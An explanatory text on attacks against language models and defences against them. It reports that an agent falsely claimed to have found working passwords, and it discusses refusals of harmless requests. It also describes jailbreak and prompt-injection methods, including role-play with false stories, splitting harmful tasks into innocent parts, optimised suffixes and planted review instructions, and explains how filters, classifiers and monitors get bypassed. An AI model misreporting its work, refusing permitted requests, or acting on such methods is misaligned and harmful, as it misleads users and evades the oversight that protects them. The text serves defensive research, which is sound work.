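The assistant that recommended a restaurant because of an instruction planted in a review would have flagged the attack if it had warned the diner about that review. Even without a warning, its internal activity might have differed measurably from its activity on honest reviews. If the diner had asked whether any review contained instructions for AI systems, the assistant might have pointed to the planted sentence immediately.

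Flagging an attack doesn't always stop it, either. Some of the harmful replies that Franco read began with a refusal.

### Confidence under attack

Attacks often leave a model confident in its wrong answer, so a developer cannot reliably catch them by sending doubtful inputs to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues' network was highly confident in its wrong answers, and KataGo usually stayed almost sure of winning until shortly before the adversary captured its ring.

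The toy spam classifier shows how this happens. Adding "meeting" three times to the message that scored 5 lowers its score to −1, or a 27% chance of spam, which is still a fairly uncertain prediction. Adding it ten times lowers the score to −15, or a chance of about one in three million. The classifier's confidence is calculated from the same score that the attacker is changing, so a stronger attack also makes the wrong prediction more confident.

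Low confidence can still be a sign of manipulation. Štorek and colleagues misled coding assistants by renaming variables, and the new names tended to lower the models' confidence. However, the search program that chose the names selected them partly because they had this effect.

### Harmfulness and refusal

With language models, researchers can also check whether a network represents a request as harmful while it complies. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this often happens in the chat versions of three small open-weight models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

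Zhao and colleagues recorded the network's activity at the last token of the request and again at the last of the marker tokens that close the user's turn. At each point they computed two averages, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They could then score any other request by which average it resembled more:

score = cos(h, H) − cos(h, A)

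In this formula, h is the activity for the new request, H is the average for refused harmful requests, and A is the average for answered harmless ones. The function cos measures how similar two directions are, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. If h has a similarity of 0.7 to H and 0.5 to A, the score is +0.2, and the request counts as resembling the harmful ones.

The requests that the models handled wrongly were the most informative. At the end of the request, harmful requests that a model answered mostly resembled other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused mostly resembled other harmless ones. At the last marker, both instead resembled requests that the model treated the same way. The network therefore seems to represent harmfulness at the end of the request and the decision to refuse a few tokens later. Consistent with this, Llama 3 refused 96.0%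 of harmful requests with the markers and only 58.9% without them.

Resemblance doesn't show that the network uses either signal, so Zhao and colleagues tested this with a technique called steering. They took the difference between the two averages at each point and added it to the network's activity as it processed harmless requests. With the best settings on Llama 3, adding the harmfulness signal made the model refuse 94% of these requests, and adding the refusal signal made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness signal had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

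To separate the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal, researchers asked each model whether a harmless request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer was "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. Adding the harmfulness signal pushed the answer towards "Certainly", as if the request had become dangerous, while adding the refusal signal generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the two signals do different things.

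Zhao and colleagues then used the harmfulness signal alone to classify requests that the models had handled wrongly. The table shows how often these classifications were correct. A signal that only tracked the model's behaviour would score 0%, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Request | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered after an optimised suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
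| Harmful, answered after persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Harmful, answered inside a jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Harmful, answered without a jailbreak | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Harmless, refused | 100% | 78.5% | 91.6% |

The suffixes seem to suppress refusal while leaving the representation of harm almost intact. Persuasion often changes that representation too, since between 25% and 58% of the successful persuasion jailbreaks registered as harmless. The harm signal was also little better than chance for harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered without any jailbreak.

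Further training can also separate the two signals. After Zhao and colleagues trained the models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, the models accepted new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. Research on models that process images is consistent with this. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) summarises findings that jailbreaks tend to succeed more often when refusal signals are delayed or suppressed.

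Zhao and colleagues call the harmfulness signal the model's "belief", which suggests more than they measured. Researchers can read the signal, but it may have little effect on what the model writes. Manipulation can also involve harmless requests, such as a planted request to rank a restaurant first. To recognise this as manipulation, the assistant would have to represent who made the request, which the models studied by Ye and colleagues did poorly.

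### Asking the model and letting it reason

Some indirect evidence suggests that models that give harmful answers under attack can help to recognise such answers when asked to rate them. In the experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues and by Bisconti and colleagues, some of the models under attack also rated the responses, and people mostly agreed with the combined verdicts. But these verdicts drew on several models' ratings, and they concerned the harm in a reply, not the manipulation in a request.

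Researchers could test recognition directly by showing a model a conversation in which it had just followed a jailbreak or a planted instruction, and asking whether anyone had manipulated it. They would need to ask the same about ordinary conversations, because a model that always said yes would seem to catch every attack. Even a correct answer wouldn't show that the model had noticed the manipulation earlier, because the question itself can draw attention to it. For example, asking whether a review contained instructions prompts the model to look for them.

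A model that reasons before replying may raise such questions unprompted, and this appears to help. In Conley and Chang's tests of Grok 4.1 Fast, turning on reasoning cut the attack success rate by about 30% for single messages and by about half for conversations. But this result comes from one model, and over 40% of the conversational attacks still worked. Reasoning also starts from the text the attacker supplied, so if a false story makes a request look legitimate, a model can reason carefully from it to the wrong conclusion.

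### Tasks split into innocent parts

Sometimes the input doesn't contain enough information for anyone to recognise the attack. Suppose a homework assistant refuses to write essays but will write sample paragraphs. A pupil opens five conversations and asks for one paragraph in each. No conversation contains a request for an essay, so even a perfect judge would have no grounds for refusing.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how much this matters for agents. They wrote 253 harmful tasks for a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, messaging and file storage. Almost half the tasks involved financial crime or tampering with audit records. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to split each task into about six parts. They then gave the parts to an agent one at a time and cleared the conversation after each, as if the requests came from different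 accounts.

The seven agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Six of them gave similar results, while Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model, refused much less often from the start.

| Outcome | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed, six agents | 2.8% or less | 42.7–68.3% |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

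A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its parts, so agents refused individual parts even less often. If an agent refused 10% of split tasks, each with six parts, and its refusals were independent, it would have declined about 1.7% of the parts.

Kothamasu and colleagues see the results as a failure of existing safeguards, which is a fair description of the whole service but a harsh judgment of the model. Separate safety classifiers labelled about 97% of the parts harmless, and an agent that refused those parts would also have refused honest employees. The agents had some chance to work out the purpose, though, because the results of earlier parts stayed in the simulated workplace.

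Greater ability to reason did not remove the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than their developers' smaller models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking rather than to the models recognising the attack. They left every model's reasoning at its default setting, so the experiment doesn't show whether more reasoning would have led to more refusals.

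### A formal argument and its assumptions

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues tried to prove that such failures are unavoidable. They define censorship as any method that restricts a model's inputs or outputs to a set of permitted texts. The censor passes on permitted texts and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal.

Their main theorem is about censors that judge the meaning of outputs. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code to its output, that the user may be able to decode the result, and that the censor doesn't know which code the model used. A forbidden text stays forbidden when encoded, because the user can recover the original.

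Now suppose that P, the set of permitted texts, contains some texts but not others. Some code then turns a forbidden text into a permitted one. For example, if a language has only two texts, a forbidden recipe and a permitted poem, a code can swap them, so the poem may be the recipe in encoded form. A censor that must never let the recipe through, even encoded, has to block the poem too. The same reasoning applies to every text in P, so the censor can only permit everything or nothing.

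The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it gives little indication of how often a censor would fail. It treats any text that could be a disguise as if it were one, whereas a developer who can tolerate a small risk would ask how likely the disguise is. The model must also learn the code from somewhere, usually the user's input, where a censor could look for it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem does not cover censors that read both inputs and outputs.

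A request can contain a computer program, and Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A cautious filter could also reject every program it can't analyse, but it would then refuse many harmless ones.

Their argument about split tasks does not depend on codes. They write a forbidden text w as

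w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where e₁ to eₙ are permitted parts and S is the structure that combines them. If the user asks for each part in a separate conversation and already knows S, the censor never sees w. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. In the extreme case, a system that allows only two different outputs could still leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. At 8 bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations.

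The argument assumes that the censor judges each conversation alone. A real provider can compare requests from one account or look for accounts that behave alike, and 8,000 similar conversations would stand out. Glukhov and colleagues expect mosaic prompts to work even against censors that look beyond single conversations. An attacker with enough accounts might manage it, but the formula doesn't prove this, because it leaves out the provider's ability to link conversations.

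It also assumes that the user knows how the parts fit together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model that supplies letters of the alphabet doesn't help someone who must already know the forbidden text to arrange them. The danger therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in the parts and how much in S. For this reason, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes an attacker who doesn't know the answer and needs a strong model to find it.

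The agent experiments suggest that this assumption often holds for office computer systems. GPT-4o worked out how to divide the tasks, so an attacker does not need to know S. The attacker also could not easily have replaced the strong agents, since a small Llama model without safety training refused none of the whole tasks but completed none of them. However, GPT-4o received details of the simulated workplace that a real attacker would have to discover.

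### The espionage campaign reported in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who told the model a false story and split their work into smaller tasks. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

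The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. In a shorter post published with the report, Anthropic gives a slightly different account, in which they told Claude it was an employee of such a firm. Their software split the campaign into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, such as checking whether a password worked.

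Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, told Congress in December 2025 that the attackers used many accounts, with separate instances of Claude working on parts of attacks against different targets (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

Graham said one of Anthropic's automated monitoring systems triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Anthropic says the sustained activity revealed the attack. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.) The monitoring system thus had information about the pattern of activity that was not available to any single instance of Claude.

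It is harder to say why Claude complied. Anthropic calls role-play the key, which would make the case resemble the persuasion jailbreaks that changed Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness signal. But Claude might have carried out the split tasks even without the role-play. The attackers' software also used Claude to divide up the larger attacks, so some instances may have seen more of the plan than others. Missing information would be less able to explain why those instances complied. Measurements of Claude's internal activity during the campaign could help distinguish these explanations.

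Outside experts mostly questioned other parts of the account. Toby Murray, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, noted that the report gave no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could use to check whether the same group had attacked them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, also wrote that Claude Code seemed to work more reliably for the attackers than it usually does. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work.

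Other critics doubted Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some experts thought the company had played down the human role, perhaps for marketing. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a US senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture".

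The missing indicators are a serious weakness, because outsiders can't check Anthropic's account without them. Graham said that Anthropic had shared them with partners, including other AI companies, but that doesn't help the public. The dispute over how much of the work Claude did matters less here, because it doesn't affect whether Claude accepted the false story. The only evidence that Claude accepted it comes from Anthropic's records.

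### Refusing honest requests

Models also make the opposite mistake and refuse harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a python process", which means stopping a program written in Python. The wording resembles a question about killing a snake. Safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests more often can also make it refuse more of these harmless lookalikes.

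Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal correctly marked 78.5–100% of the needlessly refused requests as harmless. A model can therefore refuse a request even when it has correctly read it as harmless, probably because of the surface wording.

Recent models seem to have learned the classic examples. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on 7,664 requests sent to six models and describes the older test sets for needless refusals as close to saturated. Models may have become better at judging innocent requests, or developers may simply have trained them on requests like those in the tests.

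Models still have difficulty judging claims of permission. Such claims usually worked in the attackers' logs that Cisco Talos analysed. Yet *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that appeals to legal authority made small models refuse more of the harmless requests in its tests, and it cites cybersecurity research where explicit authorisation had the same effect. A claim of permission might therefore help an attacker with one model but make another refuse an honest lawyer or security tester.

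A refusal rate alone can't distinguish good judgment from general suspicion, since a model that refuses everything stops every attack. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on biological research questions, therefore includes 15 requests that a model ought to refuse alongside its 141 main ones. *RefusalBench* also counts requests blocked by the provider's filter as refusals, while the door-in-the-face study records them separately, so the same service could have a higher refusal rate in *RefusalBench*.

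When attackers are rare, most of the people a model refuses will be honest, even if the model is accurate. Suppose 100,000 users say they are authorised to test a network, and 100 of them are lying. A model that catches 95% of the liars and wrongly suspects 2% of the others will refuse 95 attackers and 1,998 honest users, so about 95% of its refusals will be mistakes. A developer could reduce these mistakes by making the model less suspicious, but it would then catch fewer liars.

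## How defences fare against attackers who adapt

A developer can train a model to resist attacks, put filters around it, or restrict what its output can do. Each of these defences has stopped existing attacks. But an adaptive attacker designs a new attack to get past the defence, so success against old attacks may be weak evidence that the defence will stop new ones.

### Training on attacks

KataGo's creator used adversarial training against the ring attack. Its aim differs from that of ordinary training, which looks for weights θ that give a low average loss L on ordinary examples. In its full form, adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after an attacker has changed every example:

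min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, δ is any change the attacker is allowed to make, and E is the average over the training examples. The inner part finds the permitted change that most increases the loss on each example, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

Suppose a developer has two classifiers for cats and dogs. The first has an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary pictures and 2.3 under the worst attack. The second has losses of 0.3 and 0.7. Ordinary training favours the first classifier because 0.1 is less than 0.3, and adversarial training favours the second because 0.7 is less than 2.3.

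The second classifier is less accurate on ordinary pictures, as robust classifiers often are. If fragile features carry real information about the label, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, a model that learns not to rely on them loses some accuracy.

Adversarial training also takes much more computing than ordinary training. No formula gives the most damaging change to a picture, so developers approximate it with a search such as projected gradient descent. A ten-step search needs ten gradient calculations for each example before the one that updates the weights, so training takes about eleven times as much computing.

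The inner search takes far more computation with text. Greedy coordinate gradient takes 256,000 queries to optimise one suffix, so running it once on each of 10,000 training requests would take 2.56 billion queries. The suffixes would also go out of date as the weights changed. Collecting a list of attacks beforehand and training on that takes much less computation.

A fixed list is weaker because it replaces the worst of all permitted changes in the formula with the worst change on the list, which is never worse and usually much milder. Training can therefore push the loss on the list close to zero while the true worst case stays as bad as before. If a developer trains the toy spam filter on messages padded with "meeting", the filter may learn to ignore that word, and spammers can switch to "agenda". A developer who searched for new attacks after every update might find "agenda" first.

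Nasr and colleagues draw the same lesson from a decade of work on images. Only training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. Even this training may not be enough when many different attacks are possible, since KataGo still lost to a new ring attack after nine rounds of it.

### What a certificate covers

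Even after a thorough search for attacks, a stronger search might find a more damaging one. A certified guarantee rules this out for a particular input by proving that no permitted change to that input can alter the model's answer.

For a linear classifier the proof takes one line. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, weights averaging 0.1 in size and a limit of 0.01 on each change, the attacker could move the score by at most 1.0. An input that scores −0.6 gets no certificate, because an attacker could push it above zero. An input that scores −1.5 does get one, because it can't rise above −0.5. In general, the answer for x is certain to stay the same if

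|g(x)| > ε·Σ|wᵢ|

where g(x) is the score, ε is the largest change to any feature, and the sum adds up the sizes of the weights. This holds against every attacker, however much computing power they have.

Calculating exactly how much the score can change is usually impractical for a large neural network, so certification methods compute an upper limit on the change instead. If this limit is too high, the method will fail to certify some inputs that are safe.

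A certificate guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too. It also covers only the changes specified in its definition. A guarantee about small changes to pixels does not cover rotating the picture or wearing a mask.

For text, a developer might define the permitted changes as swapping words for listed synonyms. With five choices for each of 20 words, a message has about 95 trillion versions. If the filter is linear, the developer can still find the version most likely to get past it by checking 100 words, because each word adds to the score separately. But if a spammer writes a different message, the certificate doesn't cover it. A jailbreak can be any text, so it is hard even to say what a useful certificate should cover.

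### Filters and rare attacks

When attacks are rare, most of the requests that a filter flags or a cautious model refuses will come from honest users. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it will flag 99 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest requests, so only about 1% of the 10,098 flagged requests will be attacks.

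Catching the one missed attack would hardly change the share of flagged requests that are attacks. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% would raise that share to about 17%, because the filter would then flag only 500 honest requests.

The developer could also have a second filter recheck the flagged requests. If it had the same error rates as the first filter and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 98 of the attacks and about 100 honest requests, so about half of the remaining flags would be correct. Real filters tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit.

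The 99% figure is also less reassuring against an adaptive attacker, because it is an average over the attacks in a test and the attacker looks for the 1% that get through.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its constitutional classifiers. These filters try to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit explaining school chemistry but not how to obtain restricted chemicals.

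A language model writes example requests and replies of each kind on the list. Anthropic then varies these by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples. In the first version, the company trained one filter on requests and another on replies. The second filter reassessed the reply after every token, so it could stop a reply partway through.

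*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype defence. Participants could win up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 3,242. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The best report got fully detailed answers to five.

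The software developer Simon Willison objected to this goal because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose it because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with nearly all of them. In their simple illustration, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

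That reasoning is sound for a novice who depends entirely on the model. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, and a more knowledgeable attacker might need help with only one or two of them. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for attackers who already have some expertise.

The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. However, those tests used attacks prepared in advance, and the people who spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks were attacking the prototype rather than the improved version.

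A public test followed in February 2025. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers redesigned the defence after further testing found attacks that the first version missed, although two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The first version checked replies without the request, so the researchers replaced its two filters with an "exchange" filter that checks both together.

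This worked better but took 50% more computation, so they added a lighter filter to decide which exchanges the heavier one should check. In the final design, the lighter filter is a probe, which reuses numbers the model has already computed while writing its reply. For an open model with a common design, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate filter.

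The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter, and the system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_filter

Averaging the probe's and the filter's scores helps because the two make different mistakes. If the probe gives a harmful exchange a score of 2 and the filter gives it −1, the combined score is 0.65, so the exchange still counts as harmful if the threshold is below 0.65.

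The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, first version = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange filter alone | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
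| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the fall in cost. Anthropic says the final system costs about 1% as much to run as Claude Opus 4. It also says the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the original system's, but that figure uses the 0.38% rate from the 2025 paper as its baseline. The first version in the table refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop within the table is only about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one.

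The evidence on robustness is weaker than the rates suggest because the counts are small. If the final system were as vulnerable as the exchange filter alone, 198,000 similar attempts would produce 1.75 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none almost half the time. If it were as vulnerable as the first version, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in the models protected, the questions and the prizes.

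Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but a contest can end without one because the best attackers did not enter. In the contest for the system with two filters in sequence, no one found a universal jailbreak that gave full answers to every question. Expert red-teamers outside the contest later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

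Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is much harder to manipulate than its output, which would make probes a stronger defence. Zhao and colleagues' experiments on small models gave mixed evidence. Optimised suffixes left the internal signal of harm almost intact, but persuasion often changed it.

### Limiting what planted text can do

Prompt injection allows a different kind of defence, because developers can limit what outside text makes an assistant do. *Defeating prompt injections by design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposed one such defence, called CaMeL. It divides the assistant's work between two models (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*).

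Suppose a user asks the assistant to find the best-reviewed restaurant nearby and email its name to Anna. The first model sees this request but not the reviews. It writes a short program that fetches the reviews, uses the second model to pick the best-reviewed restaurant, and emails the name to Anna. The second model reads the reviews but has no access to email or any other tool.

Ordinary software then runs the program. A sentence planted in a review might change the second model's answer, but it can't add a step, such as forwarding the diner's bookings to the restaurant owner, because the program already existed when the assistant fetched the reviews. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, meaning that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which actions are possible.

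The owner can still get his restaurant recommended, because the second model's answer depends on what it reads. CaMeL limits the damage from such errors by tracking where each piece of data came from and checking the data against the developer's rules before the program uses a tool. One rule might forbid sending private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it. Such a rule would not stop a false recommendation, because Anna is allowed to read the name of a restaurant.

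This protection reduces the number of tasks the assistant can complete. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues compared defences in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) using *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with 97 user requests and 27 attacker goals. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used its developers' published figures. All the figures are for GPT-4o.

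| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Filter that removes suspicious text | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

Without an attack, the assistant completed almost 30 percentage points fewer of the user's tasks with CaMeL than without it. Part of this drop seems inherent in the design. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever Anna's latest email says, the first model can't plan the steps, because it isn't allowed to read the email. Under attack, CaMeL did slightly better than the unprotected assistant, which often obeyed the attacker and also failed at the user's task.

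Bhagwatkar and colleagues see the simple filter's perfect score in the table partly as a sign that the test is too easy. The filter stopped every attack in a fixed set, but a new attack could get past it. CaMeL's zero has a stronger basis, because its design prevents planted text from adding an action to the plan. An attacker would have to use something that the plan or the rules already allow.

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, but companies increasingly use several agents together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which each agent used CaMeL and showed that planted text could still change what the system did. Text that one agent treated as untrusted data could reach another agent as part of its instructions. They fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data.

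On a multi-agent version of *AgentDojo*, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The last two figures are close because the test contained few attacks of the relevant kind, or few that worked, so the demonstration is better evidence for the separate channels than the percentages are. The new design also reduced the number of completed tasks, but by less with more capable models, so this kind of protection may sacrifice fewer tasks as models improve at planning.

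### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, carried out the broadest test of adaptive attacks on language-model defences. They attacked twelve published defences, each with methods chosen to suit it. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The attacks were of four kinds. Gradient-based search, reinforcement learning and search guided by a language model all repeated a loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating. The fourth kind came from a public competition with $20,000 in prizes.

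The defences also fell into four groups. The first added instructions to the model's input, for example by marking where text came from or repeating the user's request at the end. The second trained the model on attacks, the third filtered its inputs or outputs, and the fourth relied on a check that was meant to be hidden from the attacker. The table shows the share of test cases in which automated adaptive attacks succeeded.

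| Approach | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Added instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector | about 90% or more |
| Filter | PromptGuard | over 90% |
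| Filter | Model Armor | about 90% or more |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

MetaSecAlign let only 2% of the fixed attacks in *AgentDojo* succeed, but the adaptive search raised the success rate to 96%. The defence had learned to resist attacks like those in its training. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the table can't rank them. It is useful for showing the gap between these rates and the ones the defences' developers had reported.

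The results also depended heavily on the target model. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. Any new defence tested on that model with the fixed attack would therefore have scored perfectly, even if it did nothing. On Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 30% of cases and the adaptive search in 100%.

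PIGuard resisted attacks best of the four filters, but it flagged so much harmless material that the assistant became far less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of *AgentDojo* tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard. Protect AI's filter reduced task completion by the same amount and stopped fewer attacks. Both filters reduced it about as much as CaMeL does, but they lack the guarantee that CaMeL's design provides.

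Together, the participants succeeded in all 29 scenarios, compared with 69% for the search program, but much of that advantage came from how many people took part. Only three people attempted every scenario. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the program. The program also ran only once per scenario, and might have done better if it had started again after failing.

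The results look different when measured per attempt, because most human attempts failed. In the scenario with MELON, participants succeeded in 11.1% of attempts on an unprotected version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasoned before acting, and in only 0.4% when MELON protected it. The success rate rose with some other defences. With PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it went from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the participants' skill or persistence probably differed between the protected and unprotected versions.

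Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or similar designs, because most of their attacks would have failed automatically against a plan made in advance. Their results are therefore strong evidence against defences that rely on a model or filter to recognise attacks, but very little evidence against defences that restrict what the model can do. They suggest testing designs like CaMeL on tasks where the right action depends on the outside text.

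### Layers, budgets and bans

The researchers mostly tested defences one at a time, whereas a real system may combine several. They partly tested such combinations by adding the other defences to MetaSecAlign. Adding PIGuard reduced the search's success rate from 96% to 64%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the assistant completed from 73% to 38%.

Another objection is that the attackers had large budgets. Nasr and colleagues accept this, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their reinforcement-learning attack ran 32 sessions of five attempts each, and their search program was allowed 800 queries per case. But successful searches usually finished early, with a median of between 13 and 110 queries before the first success, depending on the defence and the model.

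Even a few rounds of feedback may be enough for attackers to get past a defence. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, limited attackers to ten rounds per page and still recorded average success rates of about 92% against two kinds of defended web agent. The tests used mock websites, where nobody was watching for suspicious activity.

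Monitoring is the most important thing that such experiments leave out. After its public test, Anthropic pointed out that a deployed service can investigate users who repeatedly trigger its filters and update the filters when it finds a weakness. Anthropic did neither during the test. An automatic grader also told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a novice trying to make a weapon would struggle to judge.

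Banning accounts can considerably reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, and the provider closes an account after five failures. One account gives the attacker about a 5% chance of success, compared with 63% for 100 attempts without a ban. An attacker with 20 accounts can make 100 attempts, which restores the 63% chance unless the provider notices that the accounts are linked.

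This protection is weaker against prompt injection. The restaurant owner can practise on his own copy of the assistant, using reviews that nobody else will read, and then post the one that works. A provider that watches only for repeated failures may see nothing unusual in the diner's account, because the diner has asked an ordinary question and the attack succeeds the first time.

Rapid fixes are similarly limited, because a provider can retrain its filters only on attacks it has already discovered, and the next attacker can look for a different one. The fix still protects users from anyone who would have copied the old attack. Nasr and colleagues likewise consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may be most of the people a provider has to stop.

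## How much skill, time and money an attack takes

Some attack nearly always exists, so a provider that can stop most attackers but not the best ones needs to know how much work it takes to get past its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

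A yes-or-no test would have given all of those systems the same grade. Testing laboratories have the same problem with safes. A skilled person with good tools can eventually open any safe, so the laboratories rate each one by how many minutes that takes.

Safeguards can be useful even if every one of them eventually fails. UK AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable models delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives everyone else time to prepare.

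### Hours, queries, dollars and attempts

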